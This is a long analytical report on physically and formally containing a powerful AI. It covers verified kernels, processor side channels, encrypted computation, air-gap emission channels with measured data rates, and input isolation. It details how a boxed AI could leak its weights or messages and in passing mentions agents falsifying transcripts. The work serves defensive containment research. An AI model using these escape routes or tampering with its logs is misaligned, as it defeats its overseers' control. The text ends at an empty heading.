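Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a chain of such proofs. One shows that the seL4 kernel's C source code does what the specification describes and nothing more. On some processors, another shows that the machine code matches the C code. Further proofs show that the kernel stops a program from changing data or learning other programs' information without permission, and from interfering with other programs'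 use of the machine.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the original version had 8,700 lines of C, of which the team verified 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each verified line of code. Design, documentation, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years, some of which went into new research and tools. The proofs have grown a good deal since. *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on automated proving, counts roughly 66,900 theorem-style statements in the project's files.

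The Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the team finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of code and assumption that the proofs did not cover. This comparison is more informative than the verified code's record alone, because the same people wrote both kinds of code for the same kernel.

In a box, a kernel like seL4 could isolate the AI's program from the logs and tripwires on the same machine. An AI that fully controlled its own program still could not rewrite the record of what it had done. This would help with one of July's most troubling behaviours, agents trying to falsify their transcripts, but it would not help if a scorer accepts whatever the agent submits without checking it.

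The guarantee holds only under the conditions that the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. Several of these matter a great deal for a box that holds an AI.

| What the proofs assume | Why it matters for a box |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on Arm chips) are correct | People have reviewed this code but have not proved it correct |
| About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a correct state | Tampering at startup could undermine everything that follows |
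| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A faulty or altered chip voids the guarantee |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | The accelerator chips that run large AI models usually access memory directly |
| The model includes every channel that can carry information | The developers know this is false, because the model leaves out timing |

The accelerators are probably the largest obstacle. *The AGI Containment Problem* warned in 2016 that graphics processors, the chips on which most large models run, have highly complex internal software and share memory with the host computer, but lack the protections that ordinary processors have. For their proof to apply, the seL4 developers require a formally verified driver for any such device. A large AI model also needs many processors, and the developers have not yet verified configurations that use several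 processor cores at once, in which they have found defects. A proof about the kernel would therefore cover a small, important part of the machine and leave the rest unproved.

What has been proved also varies by chip. Heiser (2026) did not expect the proof that information stays private on 64-bit Arm processors to be complete until the middle of the year, well over a decade after the original correctness proof.

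### Leaks below the model

A proof about software describes the hardware as programmers see it: memory holds what a program last wrote there, and each instruction has a defined result. Real chips have properties that this description leaves out. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the example of the cache, a small, fast memory where processors keep recently used data. When two programs share a cache, one can learn about the other without either breaking a rule about who may read what. It can notice that some of its own memory has become slow to read, and infer which part of memory the other program has been using.

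Spectre, a family of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, comes from the same gap. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache and affect the timing of later operations. In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Paul Kocher and colleagues read protected memory on one laptop chip at about 10 kilobytes per second. Copying a terabyte of weights at that speed would take a little over three years. If a receiver could pass everything on, a single leak of this kind would therefore use about six times the budget that keeps the weights in for twenty years.

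Rowhammer violates a different assumption, that memory changes only when something writes to it. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges, packed so closely that heavy use of one row of cells can change the bits in the next. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Yoongu Kim and colleagues, 2014) reports such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested. *The AGI Containment Problem* notes that attackers had used the effect from inside a JavaScript interpreter, software that is supposed to keep programs away from the machine's memory. Even a flawless kernel can't reliably enforce its permissions if the memory that stores them can be changed this way.

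Spectre and Rowhammer did not refute the seL4 proofs, because Spectre uses timing, which the proofs exclude, and Rowhammer breaks the assumption that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. But both show how a superintelligence might defeat a formally verified system, by looking for facts about the machine that the people who wrote the assumptions didn't know. In both cases, the vulnerable chips had been on sale for years before anyone published the problem.

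In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) proposed that the operating system close the timing gap. The kernel, which already divides memory between programs, would also divide or reset the shared parts of a processor whose state affects speed. Ge built this into an experimental version of seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors. In this version, groups of programs that must not communicate can each have their own copy of the kernel, and the system takes its protective steps when it switches between groups.

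Proving that this works is harder. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof is possible, but only for hardware that meets a contract with the operating system, essentially that the operating system can divide or reset every shared part of the chip that affects timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on seL4's existing proofs, in which each group of programs already gets fixed slices of time in a fixed order. Trustworthy Systems' page *The seL4 verification project* still lists time protection and the multi-core kernel as work in progress.

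The owners of a box can avoid much of this trouble more cheaply by giving the AI a machine to itself and putting the logs, monitors and output equipment on other machines. A timing leak inside a processor can only be received by something on the same processor, and nothing else would be running there. Cloud companies share processors between customers to save money, but the owners of a box could afford not to. However, separate machines still give off physical signals into the room, and they still have to communicate with one another.

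### Proofs that AI writes

The main argument against formally verifying more of a box has been the labour involved, which AI is quickly reducing. Much of the work in a project like seL4 is showing that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. For example, if a program can reach only its own memory before the kernel handles a request, that is still true afterwards.

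*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that builds such proofs one step at a time, with a language model proposing each step and fixed rules repairing mistakes in it. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026) reports that an AI prover completed about 52% of 660 theorems from seL4, compared with 27% for earlier attempts. These theorems already had human proofs, so the test doesn't show that AI could have planned the whole project. But the figure is ten months old, which is a long time in this field.

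A small, separate program checks each step of a proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it, and even a boxed system could contribute. People still have to read the statement that was proved and check that it is the one they wanted. If AIs continue to take on this work, verified drivers, multi-core kernels and perhaps whole operating systems could become affordable. The weakest remaining assumptions would then be about the hardware. Software proofs can't remove these, because someone has to confirm by measurement that a chip matches its model.

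The same skill also helps an attacker. A system that can prove a kernel correct can presumably also see why a proof fails, and a failed proof often points to a flaw. Defenders gain more from the skill if they use it before the box goes into service, since they can repair the flaws they find.

### Running the AI under encryption

A more radical proposal avoids trusting the computer. Homomorphic encryption allows a machine to calculate with data that it can't read. Suppose someone encrypts the numbers 3 and 4 and sends them to a computer. The computer combines the two encrypted numbers and returns a third, which it can't read either. Whoever has the key decrypts the result and gets 7. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could handle any computation.

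The next year Paul Christiano, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), suggested running a dangerous AI entirely in this form. The machine would hold the AI's program, memory and thoughts as encrypted data and compute on it without the key. Christiano supposed that researchers could automatically verify that an AI was safe. The box would then release a result only if it passed that check. As with proof-carrying code, the check may reject some safe AIs, but it must reject every AI it can't verify as safe.

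The gatekeepers would keep the key on a separate machine used only to decrypt approved outputs. This machine could be very simple, which would make it a good candidate for formal verification. It would have to decrypt only the results of the agreed computation, because decrypting anything else could reveal the AI's thoughts or even help an attacker recover the key.

Unlike other barriers, this arrangement keeps the machine that runs the AI from reading the data it processes, so the machine can't take a different path depending on what the AI is thinking. It carries out the same operations in the same order every time, and its running time reveals only what the designers fixed in advance, such as the length of the computation. Its memory and power use may vary with the encrypted data, but that data looks like random noise to anyone without the key. If the encryption and the equipment work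 as intended, this protects against leaks through the processor and through the machine's electromagnetic and acoustic signals. A thief who copied the encrypted weights could not read them without the key.

Encryption doesn't make the decrypted output safe, and that output can persuade a gatekeeper as well as any other text. OpenAI's newer defences depend on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which encryption would hide from everyone outside. The owners could run the monitor under encryption too and decrypt only a one-bit alarm, but they would have to trust a monitor whose work they couldn't inspect. Encryption by itself also doesn't prove that the machine ran the right program, so the owners would need some other protection against tampering.

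The greatest practical obstacle is speed. Common estimates put encrypted computing at ten thousand to a million times slower than ordinary computing on the same processor. At those rates, running the box for twenty years would give the AI the equivalent of between ten minutes and eighteen hours of ordinary computing time. Engineers are designing special chips to narrow the gap. A thousandfold improvement would raise the total to between a week and two years, which could make the box useful for a few very valuable questions. Laboratories competing to release models would find even a tenfold slowdown hard to accept.

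### What the encryption rests on

Homomorphic encryption also depends on an unproved mathematical assumption. Most modern schemes rely on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, which is to find the secret numbers shared by a long list of equations when a small random error has been added to each answer. A student could solve the equations without the errors, but with them every known method takes an impractical amount of time once the problem is large enough. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

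Oded Regev gave some theoretical support for the problem's difficulty in 2005. He showed that an efficient method for solving typical cases would also give an efficient quantum method for the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Practical schemes usually rely on more structured versions of the problem, which are faster and might be easier to break. Schemes that allow computations of unlimited length usually also assume that it is safe to publish a copy of the secret key encrypted under itself.

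Two results from 2026 bear on how much confidence such assumptions deserve. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Key strength is measured as an exponent, so a key that took 2^128 steps to break would now take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, although HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

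HAWK and homomorphic encryption both use lattices, but HAWK relies on the difficulty of telling how one lattice has been rotated into another, while most homomorphic schemes rely on learning with errors. The attack therefore doesn't break homomorphic encryption. It is still a warning, because cryptographers trust an assumption largely because clever people have tried for years to defeat it and failed. Learning with errors has had two decades of scrutiny, far more than HAWK received, but almost all of it came from people. The HAWK result suggests that a capable AI can find in a few days what people missed for years.

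The other result has no direct bearing on encryption. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard hypotheses, one about how fast a computer can check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other about how fast it can find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

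The time needed to solve the first problem for a list of n numbers had seemed to grow as n², and the new method lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, even if the new method adds no other work. Both problems were already easy by a cryptographer's standards, because a computer can solve them in a time that grows as a modest power of their size. Encryption needs problems whose difficulty grows much faster. A slightly faster way to find three numbers in a list does not help solve learning with errors.

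The refutation does show that a hypothesis can be standard in its field, support a large body of other work, and still be false. Someone who relied on homomorphic encryption for twenty years would be betting that the assumed hardness of learning with errors won't also prove false, at a time when AI systems will be looking for such results. The AI inside the box would have difficulty exploiting one, because it never handles its own encrypted data. But a thief could keep a stolen copy until someone found a faster way to break the encryption, and the owners could not re-encrypt that copy. They could choose much larger keys at the start, which would protect against a partial advance like the attack on HAWK but make a slow machine even slower. They could also keep the encrypted computer behind an air gap to prevent anyone from obtaining a copy.

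## Physical signals that leave an isolated machine

An air gap removes a computer's network cables and radio links, but the running machine still gives off radio waves, sound, vibration, heat and light, and draws a varying current from the mains. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that an antenna in a parked van could pick up the picture on a computer screen inside a building. The example comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation.

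The screens Van Eck studied leaked signals by accident, but a contained AI might deliberately use its machine's emissions to send data out. The risk would depend largely on how many bits per second reached a receiver.

### How much a signal can carry

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the channel capacity of a noisy path:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency range the signal can use, in hertz (cycles per second). S and N are the average power of the signal and of the noise at the receiver. For example, a telephone line has a bandwidth of about 4,000 hertz. If the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, the line can carry at most 4,000 × log₂(101), or about 26,600 bits per second.

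Engineers usually state the ratio S/N in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The ratio is 20 dB for a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, and −30 dB for a signal one-thousandth as strong as the noise.

Each of the usual defences changes one term of the formula. Shielding and distance reduce the signal power, S. Jamming deliberately adds noise, which raises N. A filter reduces the bandwidth, B, by blocking frequencies that the equipment doesn't need.

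These measures achieve little at first. Halving the signal on the telephone line lowers its capacity by only 15%. But once the signal is far weaker than the noise, capacity falls in proportion to signal strength, so ten times as much shielding cuts the rate to a tenth. The rate never reaches zero, and Lampson made the same argument about slowdowns in a shared computer. Leaks through separate paths also add up, so 64 cables that each leak 100 bits per second leak 6,400 in total.

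No encoding can exceed the Shannon–Hartley limit, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else. But the limit the designers calculate holds only if they measure the bandwidth, signal power and noise power accurately for every path, and if the sender and receiver can't predict the noise, because a receiver that knew the noise in advance could subtract it.

### Cheating governments and boxed AIs

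In MIRI's survey, the opponent is instead the owner of a data centre, possibly a government, under a hypothetical international agreement that restricts what AI chips may do. The owner lets inspectors install devices that read all traffic to and from the chips, then tries to smuggle data around those devices. The owner can hide transmitters inside servers, run optical fibre through solid objects and station accomplices with receivers.

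A boxed AI can use only the machine it runs on, so it can't install a transmitter. The people who control the building are trying to contain it, and there may be nobody listening outside. Many of the rates in the survey are therefore far beyond what it could achieve.

In other ways, the AI is a harder opponent than the government. A government that wants to stay in the agreement loses if inspectors catch it once, so MIRI can rely partly on deterrence, for example by keeping the sensitivity of the sensors secret. An AI that expected its owners to shut it down anyway would have less to lose. The AI might also need to get only one message out, while a government training or running models in secret needs to move large amounts of data.

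It therefore matters whether an experiment added hardware or used only software on ordinary equipment. Most of the tests collected in *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) used only software. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, who carried out many of those tests, reviewed the field in *Mind The Gap* (2024). The table gives leading published results, in bits per second unless otherwise stated.

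| Path | Software on ordinary equipment | Added hardware | Standard defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 right beside the machine; 1,000 at 3 m; 1.25 at up to 137 m | Hidden antennas could extend these | Metal enclosure, distance, jamming |
| Sound in air | About 130 at 8 m with speakers; 50 at 5 m without | 800,000 at 0.7 m; 180,000 at 6 m | No speakers, soundproofing, metal panels |
| Vibration in solids | 0.5 at about 2 m | 17.4 million through 63.5 mm of steel | Air between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
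| Cooling water | No figure in either survey | 4 million across a steel–water–steel wall | A break in the water, electrical grounding |
| Power lines | 10 to 1,000 | Several million | Filters, added noise, sensors |
| Light and fibre | Hundreds, from indicator lights | Millions through hidden fibre (an estimate) | Opaque walls, control of every fibre |
| Heat | 8 per hour at 40 cm | None given | Distance, temperature control |
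| Magnetism | 40 at 1.5 m, through a metal cage | 100 through 1 mm of aluminium | Distance, thicker metal |

### Radio

Radio is the most serious of these paths for a boxed AI, because ordinary computers emit it strongly enough to carry data quickly. In a 2020 test, the fastest that MIRI found, a desktop computer with no added parts sent 300,000 bits per second to an antenna beside it, and 100,000 through a 15 cm concrete wall. The usable range was about 3 metres with a metal case and more than 8 metres with a glass panel.

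Data rates fall quickly with distance. In *RAMBO* (2024), Guri tested three desktop computers and found that the signal was 38 dB above the noise at half a metre but only 8 dB above it at 7 metres. At 1,000 bits per second, the receiver got 2% to 4% of the bits wrong at 3 metres. At 100 bits per second, it made no errors even at 7 metres. Running the software inside a virtual machine made little difference (the error rate stayed below 1%), because a virtual machine controls which data a program can reach but doesn't stop the hardware from radiating.

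The longest range in the literature comes from a test that MIRI's survey does not mention. In 2021, Shen, Liu and colleagues, in *When LoRa Meets EMR*, accepted lower speeds to reach greater distances. Outdoors, they received 14 bits per second at 40 to 72.5 metres, depending on the computer, and 1.25 bits per second at up to 137 metres. They also reported an indoor range of 250 metres, but calculated it from measurements in a room where the longest clear path was about 15 metres. When they put a laptop in a reinforced-concrete building and receivers outside, the receiver 120 metres away lost more than half of the packets.

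Yu, Fu and colleagues objected that most tests of this kind used an ideal radio environment and stationary equipment, which makes the threat less convincing. Shen and colleagues, however, placed their laptop in a library computer room among 40 desktops that radiated at the same frequency, and more than 95% of the packets still arrived. But the receiver was stationary there too, and in all these tests it belonged to the researchers, who knew what to look for.

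The standard defence is a Faraday cage, a continuous metal enclosure. By MIRI's figures, steel one millimetre thick would weaken the radio frequencies in the 2020 test by more than 1,200 dB, making it practically opaque to them. Real enclosures block far less because they have doors, vents and holes for cables. Shen and colleagues put a server in a cage of thick aluminium foil that gave about 70 dB of protection, and still received its signal in most of the places they tried, some of them behind several concrete walls. In a simulated test, one desktop's signal remained readable after a loss of 78 dB. The American and NATO standard for sensitive equipment, also known as TEMPEST, requires 100 dB. Shen and colleagues warned that a better antenna and amplifier could make up the missing 22 dB.

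Defences that run on the computer itself are much weaker. Guri considered software that watches for suspicious activity, which raised many false alarms, and software that adds interference, which slows the machine down. Malicious software with enough control of the machine could switch the interference off, and a superintelligence might well gain that control. The shielding, jammers and sensors should therefore be separate equipment that it can't reach.

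An AI's machine can also leak information without any effort by the AI. *Kraken* (2026) studied the radio emissions of a consumer graphics card running neural networks, with the antenna 25 cm away and then a metre away behind glass. The attacker is someone who listens to these emissions to try to extract the weights. Metal walls would help against this attacker too, but monitoring the AI's behaviour would not.

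### Sound, vibration and cooling water

Data rates for sound depend far more on added hardware. Purpose-built ultrasonic transmitters have sent 180,000 bits per second over 6 metres of air. For ordinary computers, Park and colleagues list rates of up to about 130 bits per second from loudspeakers, 50 from power supply noise, 3 from a hard disk, and one bit every four to eight seconds from a fan.

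High-security sites often ban speakers, a policy known as an audio gap. Replacing hard disks with solid-state drives removes another source of noise. Metal panels stop most of the remaining sound, because a boundary between air and metal reflects more than 99.99% of a sound wave's energy. Sound has to cross two such boundaries to get through a panel, so MIRI puts the total loss at about 88 dB.

The difference in data rate between purpose-built transmitters and ordinary computer parts is largest for vibration in solids. One experiment sent 17.4 million bits per second through a thick steel plate, using transducers attached with gel to clean, flat surfaces. The vibration of an ordinary computer's fan carries half a bit per second, about 35 million times less. If the owners inspect the hardware before they install the AI and find no transducers, they have dealt with nearly all of this threat.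 Space between the racks and soft mounts under them weaken any remaining vibration.

Cooling water is harder to judge because few people have tested it. It can carry sound, but the table's figure of 4 million bits per second is for sound crossing a layer of water between two steel plates, not travelling along a pipe. Water can also carry electrical signals. For a two-metre column of treated water, MIRI estimated a capacity of 1.5 million bits per second from a bandwidth of 100,000 hertz and a signal 34 dB above the noise, but those inputs give about 1.1 million. The error doesn't affect MIRI's more cautious conclusion of hundreds of thousands of bits per second, though no experiment supports that number either.

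MIRI proposes interrupting the path for sound by letting the water fall through air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure. Electrically grounding the water in the tank diverts the current to earth.

### Power lines

The mains cable is hard to eliminate as a route for signals because the machine can't run without it. Household adapters send internet traffic over electrical wiring, so MIRI treats several million bits per second as the minimum a hidden modem could achieve.

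Published figures differ on how fast software alone can send data out through a computer's power line. MIRI cites Guri and colleagues for a rate of 1,000 bits per second, while Park and colleagues give 10. The most likely explanation is the position of the receiver. Park and colleagues describe one version of the attack with a tap near the computer's socket, and another with a tap at the building's main electrical panel, where other equipment adds noise.

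These tests used ordinary computers, but a large AI runs on servers full of graphics processors, which draw far more power. *Bit2Watt* (2026) reports that a receiver recovered a 50-bit message from the power use of such hardware at 100 bits per second, without error. The test was short, but it suggests that results from desktop computers carry over to AI hardware.

A computer can also leak data through USB ports that charge small devices. *SPECTER* (October 2026) measured 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second through the charging state of a phone plugged into a computer's USB port, and up to 1 bit per second with some other devices. Some combinations of equipment didn't work, and a user might notice the device connecting and disconnecting. The machine's owners can avoid the problem by leaving nothing plugged into its USB ports.

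Manufacturers sell filters for the main power supply that are tested against the American TEMPEST specifications. These usually let through frequencies in the kilohertz range, because a filter that blocked everything just above the mains frequency would waste a lot of power. MIRI calculates that a remaining bandwidth of 10,000 hertz allows between 10,000 and 66,600 bits per second, depending on the noise. A group of eight racks has 64 power cables, which together could leak up to 4.3 million bits per second.

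A filter is therefore not enough. MIRI would add noise to each cable and use a sensor to subtract the known noise and look for a hidden signal. It expects this to reduce the leak to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still leak 3,200 bits per second in total.

### Light and fibre

A computer's indicator lights can carry hundreds of bits per second to a good optical sensor. Guri reports that cameras have received such signals from tens or hundreds of metres away. The signals need a line of sight, and an opaque wall blocks them completely, so this is one of the easiest paths to close.

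Security cameras need more care because guards will want them near the box. Park and colleagues describe a test in which infrared light carried data both ways between a camera and someone more than 30 metres away, at about 20 bits per second outwards and 85 inwards. This works only if the hostile software controls the camera, so the cameras that watch the box should belong to a separate system.

Optical fibre is the most dangerous path in the survey, though a boxed AI can't lay it and would need someone, such as a spy or a dishonest supplier, to have hidden it in advance. A fibre can be less than a millimetre thick and fit inside almost any solid object. It can also act as a microphone for vibrations, sometimes over kilometres, and MIRI expects optimised equipment could carry millions of bits per second this way.

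The approved fibres also need protection, since a dishonest owner could add light of a colour that the inspectors' sensor doesn't detect. MIRI suggests converting all light to electrical signals at the boundary and generating new light on the other side, so that none of the original light leaves. A small box could do without fibre.

### Heat and magnetism

Heat carries data extremely slowly. Two computers 40 cm apart can exchange at most 8 bits an hour by sensing each other's temperature, but they need no added hardware to do so. A thermal camera can detect a computer's temperature changes from more than 10 metres away.

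Magnetic fields carry data faster and pass through barriers that stop radio. MIRI cites 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres from a computer inside a Faraday cage, and 5 bits per second at 12.5 cm from one inside a shielded bag. Metal blocks rapidly changing fields much better than slow ones. In one experiment, a centimetre of copper barely affected frequencies below 200 hertz but completely blocked those at 100,000 hertz. Because only slow changes get out, the channel has a small bandwidth and therefore a small capacity.

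MIRI leaves heat and magnetism out of its defences because they are too slow to help a government cheat. The designers of a sealed machine can't ignore them as easily, because at 40 bits per second a magnetic signal could carry a page of text through a Faraday cage in less than seven minutes. The best protection is distance, since the signals were readable only very close to the machine. The owners could keep people and equipment several metres from the enclosure.

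### A copy and a message

MIRI would tolerate a total leak of a few thousand bits per second. It illustrates this with a model of 70 billion parameters, or weights, each stored in one byte, which makes a file of 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits per second, the file would take about three and a half years to leak. A page of text, about 16,000 bits, would take about three seconds.

| Path | Bits per second | A page of text | The 70-billion-parameter model |
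|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 40 cm | 8 per hour | 83 days | 8 million years |
| Radio, 137 m | 1.25 | 3.6 hours | 14,000 years |
| Magnetism through a cage, 1.5 m | 40 | 7 minutes | 440 years |
| Radio, 3 m | 1,000 | 16 seconds | 18 years |
| The limit in the example | 5,000 | 3 seconds | 3.5 years |
| Radio through a concrete wall | 100,000 | 0.2 seconds | 65 days |
| Hidden transducers through steel | 17.4 million | 0.001 seconds | 9 hours |

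The transfer times assume that the channel runs continuously and that a receiver records everything without error. Even so, unshielded radio is clearly fast enough to endanger the weights. Shielding is therefore a basic requirement for a box, even though the AI has no hidden equipment.

The limit also has to account for how long the confinement lasts. Over twenty years, a channel carrying 5,000 bits per second would leak the 70-billion-parameter model more than five times. To keep that model in for twenty years, the designers would have to hold the leak below about 890 bits per second, compared with about 12,700 for a terabyte of weights. Making the AI's weights more compact would therefore also make them easier to steal.

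Slowing a leak to any practical rate would not stop a message from getting out. At 1.25 bits per second, the slowest radio rate in the table, a machine would leak about 49,000 pages in twenty years.

Designers of related systems have left this problem open. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records everything entering and leaving an AI data centre. The design requires that there be no other channel, and it does not limit covert signals going in. The paper leaves for later work how much harm a very slow outward channel could do. Such a channel may do very little harm when used by a government that trains models in secret, but if a superintelligence uses it to seek outside help, the harm depends on who receives the message.

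### Who would be listening

Park and colleagues define an air-gap attack as requiring malicious software already on the isolated computer, a receiver within range, and nothing in between that disrupts the signal. Spies usually find the first condition difficult to meet, but a boxed AI meets it from the start because it is the software on the computer.

The AI's main difficulty is finding someone outside who can receive and decode its signal. In the experiments, the same people built both ends and agreed on the code beforehand. Shen and colleagues also scrambled their signal with a secret sequence shared by the sender and receiver, so that nobody else could decode it. A newly boxed AI shares no code with anyone. A radio signal that reaches a public park is useful to it only if someone there has a suitable receiver, suspects that there is a signal and works out how to read it.

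This is probably the strongest reason to think physical signals are less dangerous than the measured rates suggest, but it holds only while the AI has no accomplice. A spy could place a receiver nearby and, if the box let any information in, tell the AI how to use it. The survey's assumptions about hidden equipment would then apply to the box too.

A receiver can also be an everyday device that people carry. *SmartAttack* (2025) examined a smartwatch as the receiver for ultrasonic signals, and several of the experiments that Guri reviews used ordinary phones. Banning phones and watches near the computer is easy and removes many possible receivers. Military sites already follow a similar principle, red–black separation, which keeps equipment that handles secrets apart from equipment that doesn't. For radio signals, Guri describes a receiver-free zone of several metres around the computer.

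The receiver might even be inside the sealed environment. If the machines that hold the logs and monitors stand next to the AI's computer, heat, sound or radio could carry signals between them, but only if hostile software were running on the receiving machine too. Some distance or a metal sheet between the machines would make this harder still.

None of the real air-gap breaches in Guri's review relied on a covert physical signal. Spies got the data out on USB drives or through insiders. Like the agents of 2026, they had easier methods, so these cases show only that covert signals are rarely the best choice.

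### What suppression would take

MIRI combines four kinds of defence. Inspectors look for hidden equipment. Enclosures and filters weaken signals. Jammers add noise that the sender can't predict. Sensors monitor for signals that shouldn't be there, so a sender has to keep its signal weak to avoid detection.

The sensors have to detect signals despite the jammers. One solution is to pause the jammers for brief, unpredictable moments and listen. Another is to keep the jammers running and subtract their known noise from what the sensors receive. Engineers have done this with ordinary radios and removed 39 dB of the noise. The sensors should be close to the machine, because Shen and colleagues found that a receiver could pick up their signal from much farther away than their detectors could.

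A radio path with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz (a billion hertz) is limited to 1,000 bits per second when the signal is about 62 dB below the noise, or roughly 1.4 million times weaker. MIRI notes that tests of some existing enclosures indicate a reduction of 100 dB. The first figure compares a signal with noise and the second compares the signals inside and outside a wall, but Guri's measurements connect them. The signal was 38 dB above the noise at half a metre, so an enclosure that removed 100 dB would leave it 62 dB below, which is the required level. The receiver in that test could take in only about 60 megahertz, which lowers the limit to roughly 50 bits per second, though a better receiver would raise it.

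The cited tests covered frequencies from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz, but the TEMPEST requirement begins at 1 kilohertz. An enclosure around AI racks also needs large openings for air, water and power. MIRI acknowledged that these openings would make it hard to reach 100 dB of attenuation, and instead proposed a cheaper enclosure with bent conduits, metal mesh over the openings and jammers.

MIRI's formula multiplies the benefits of shielding and jamming. If a wall let through a ten-thousandth of the signal (−40 dB) and the noise on the other side was 160 times as strong as the original signal, the signal-to-noise ratio would be −62 dB. But the example design puts the jammer inside the enclosure with the racks, so the metal weakens the noise as much as the signal, and the two benefits don't multiply for a listener outside. The design works better against communication between racks, where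 a metal sheet can stand between the sender and a jammed receiver. For a box, where the main concern is a listener outside, shielding matters more.

MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware. The metal for the enclosure walls would cost a few hundred dollars. Power filters are probably the largest expense, and their price is uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them to order. The estimate assumes mass production for data centres around the world, so the owners of a single box would pay more, though probably still little compared with the cost of the AI.

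Guards and inspections cost extra. Taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware, and inspecting only a sample can miss a hidden device. If one rack in ten contained a device and inspectors always recognised it, inspecting ten racks at random would reveal at least one about 65% of the time, and inspecting 29 would raise this to 95%. The owners of a small box have an advantage because they can inspect every rack before they install the AI and can also choose the suppliers.

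The survey took three weeks to research. Its author called the cost estimate work in progress, asked for critical feedback on the list of channels, and expected governments to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses air-gapping as one of several layers, alongside measures such as wiping memory and repeating computations on other machines.

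MIRI's boldest claim is that the number of independent physical channels is finite and that defenders can cover them all. Researchers keep finding new ways to make a computer leak, most recently through the power supplied to USB devices, but most of these discoveries have concerned new sources within the computer. The signals still travelled as radio, light, sound, heat, magnetism or electric current. A metal wall weakens a radio signal whichever component emits it, and distance weakens all of these signals. The machine's owners could also take measures that would be impractical in a data centre, such as putting it in a vacuum chamber surrounded by concrete.

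## What the box takes in and what it is allowed to let out

Shielding and filters deal with unapproved signals, but the owners of a box also put data in and take results out on purpose. These inputs and outputs determine how much the system can learn about its owners and tell them.

### Keeping facts out

Radio and sound leaks from an isolated machine carry information out. An input side channel would bring facts about the outside world to the program on the machine. In *Side-channels*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argued that input side channels are much easier to block than output ones.

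A person outside a computer can use any physical effect, such as sound, magnetic fields or precise timing, to work out what it is computing. A program inside cannot measure these effects. If it is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, and the computer runs it correctly, then nothing in the room can affect any step of the calculation, which would be identical on another machine in another country. The program can learn only what it can infer from its inputs, and perhaps that whoever runs it has at least a certain amount of computing power.

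davidad attached two conditions. The sandbox must give the program no clock, no network and no source of randomness, and the memory must correct its own errors. The training data must also be just as likely in a universe where, say, octopus-like creatures built the AI and atoms worked differently. Games of Go that a program plays against itself pass this test, because the rules of Go contain nothing about viruses or human psychology. Simulations of randomly shaped objects moving under Newton's laws would be somewhat riskier but more useful to engineers.

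Readers of the post objected that real computers only approximate a pure mathematical function. Rounding errors in a long sum depend on how the hardware stores numbers and divides up the work, so they reveal a little about the machine. Large models also run on many processors at once, and if the order they finish in affects the result, the program has a crude clock, which most known processor attacks need. davidad replied that engineers can make parallel processors work in a fixed order. Blockchain systems already run programs deterministically, because every computer on the network must reach the same result.

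Stray radiation can flip a bit in memory, which no programmer can prevent. davidad cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. A thousand devices running for twenty years would total about 175 million hours, so the expected number of faults is between 0.04 and 3.5. Each fault would add a little noise but no useful information about the outside world. The study's rates don't cover attacks like Rowhammer, in which a program causes the faults itself.

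### What a mind could infer from very little

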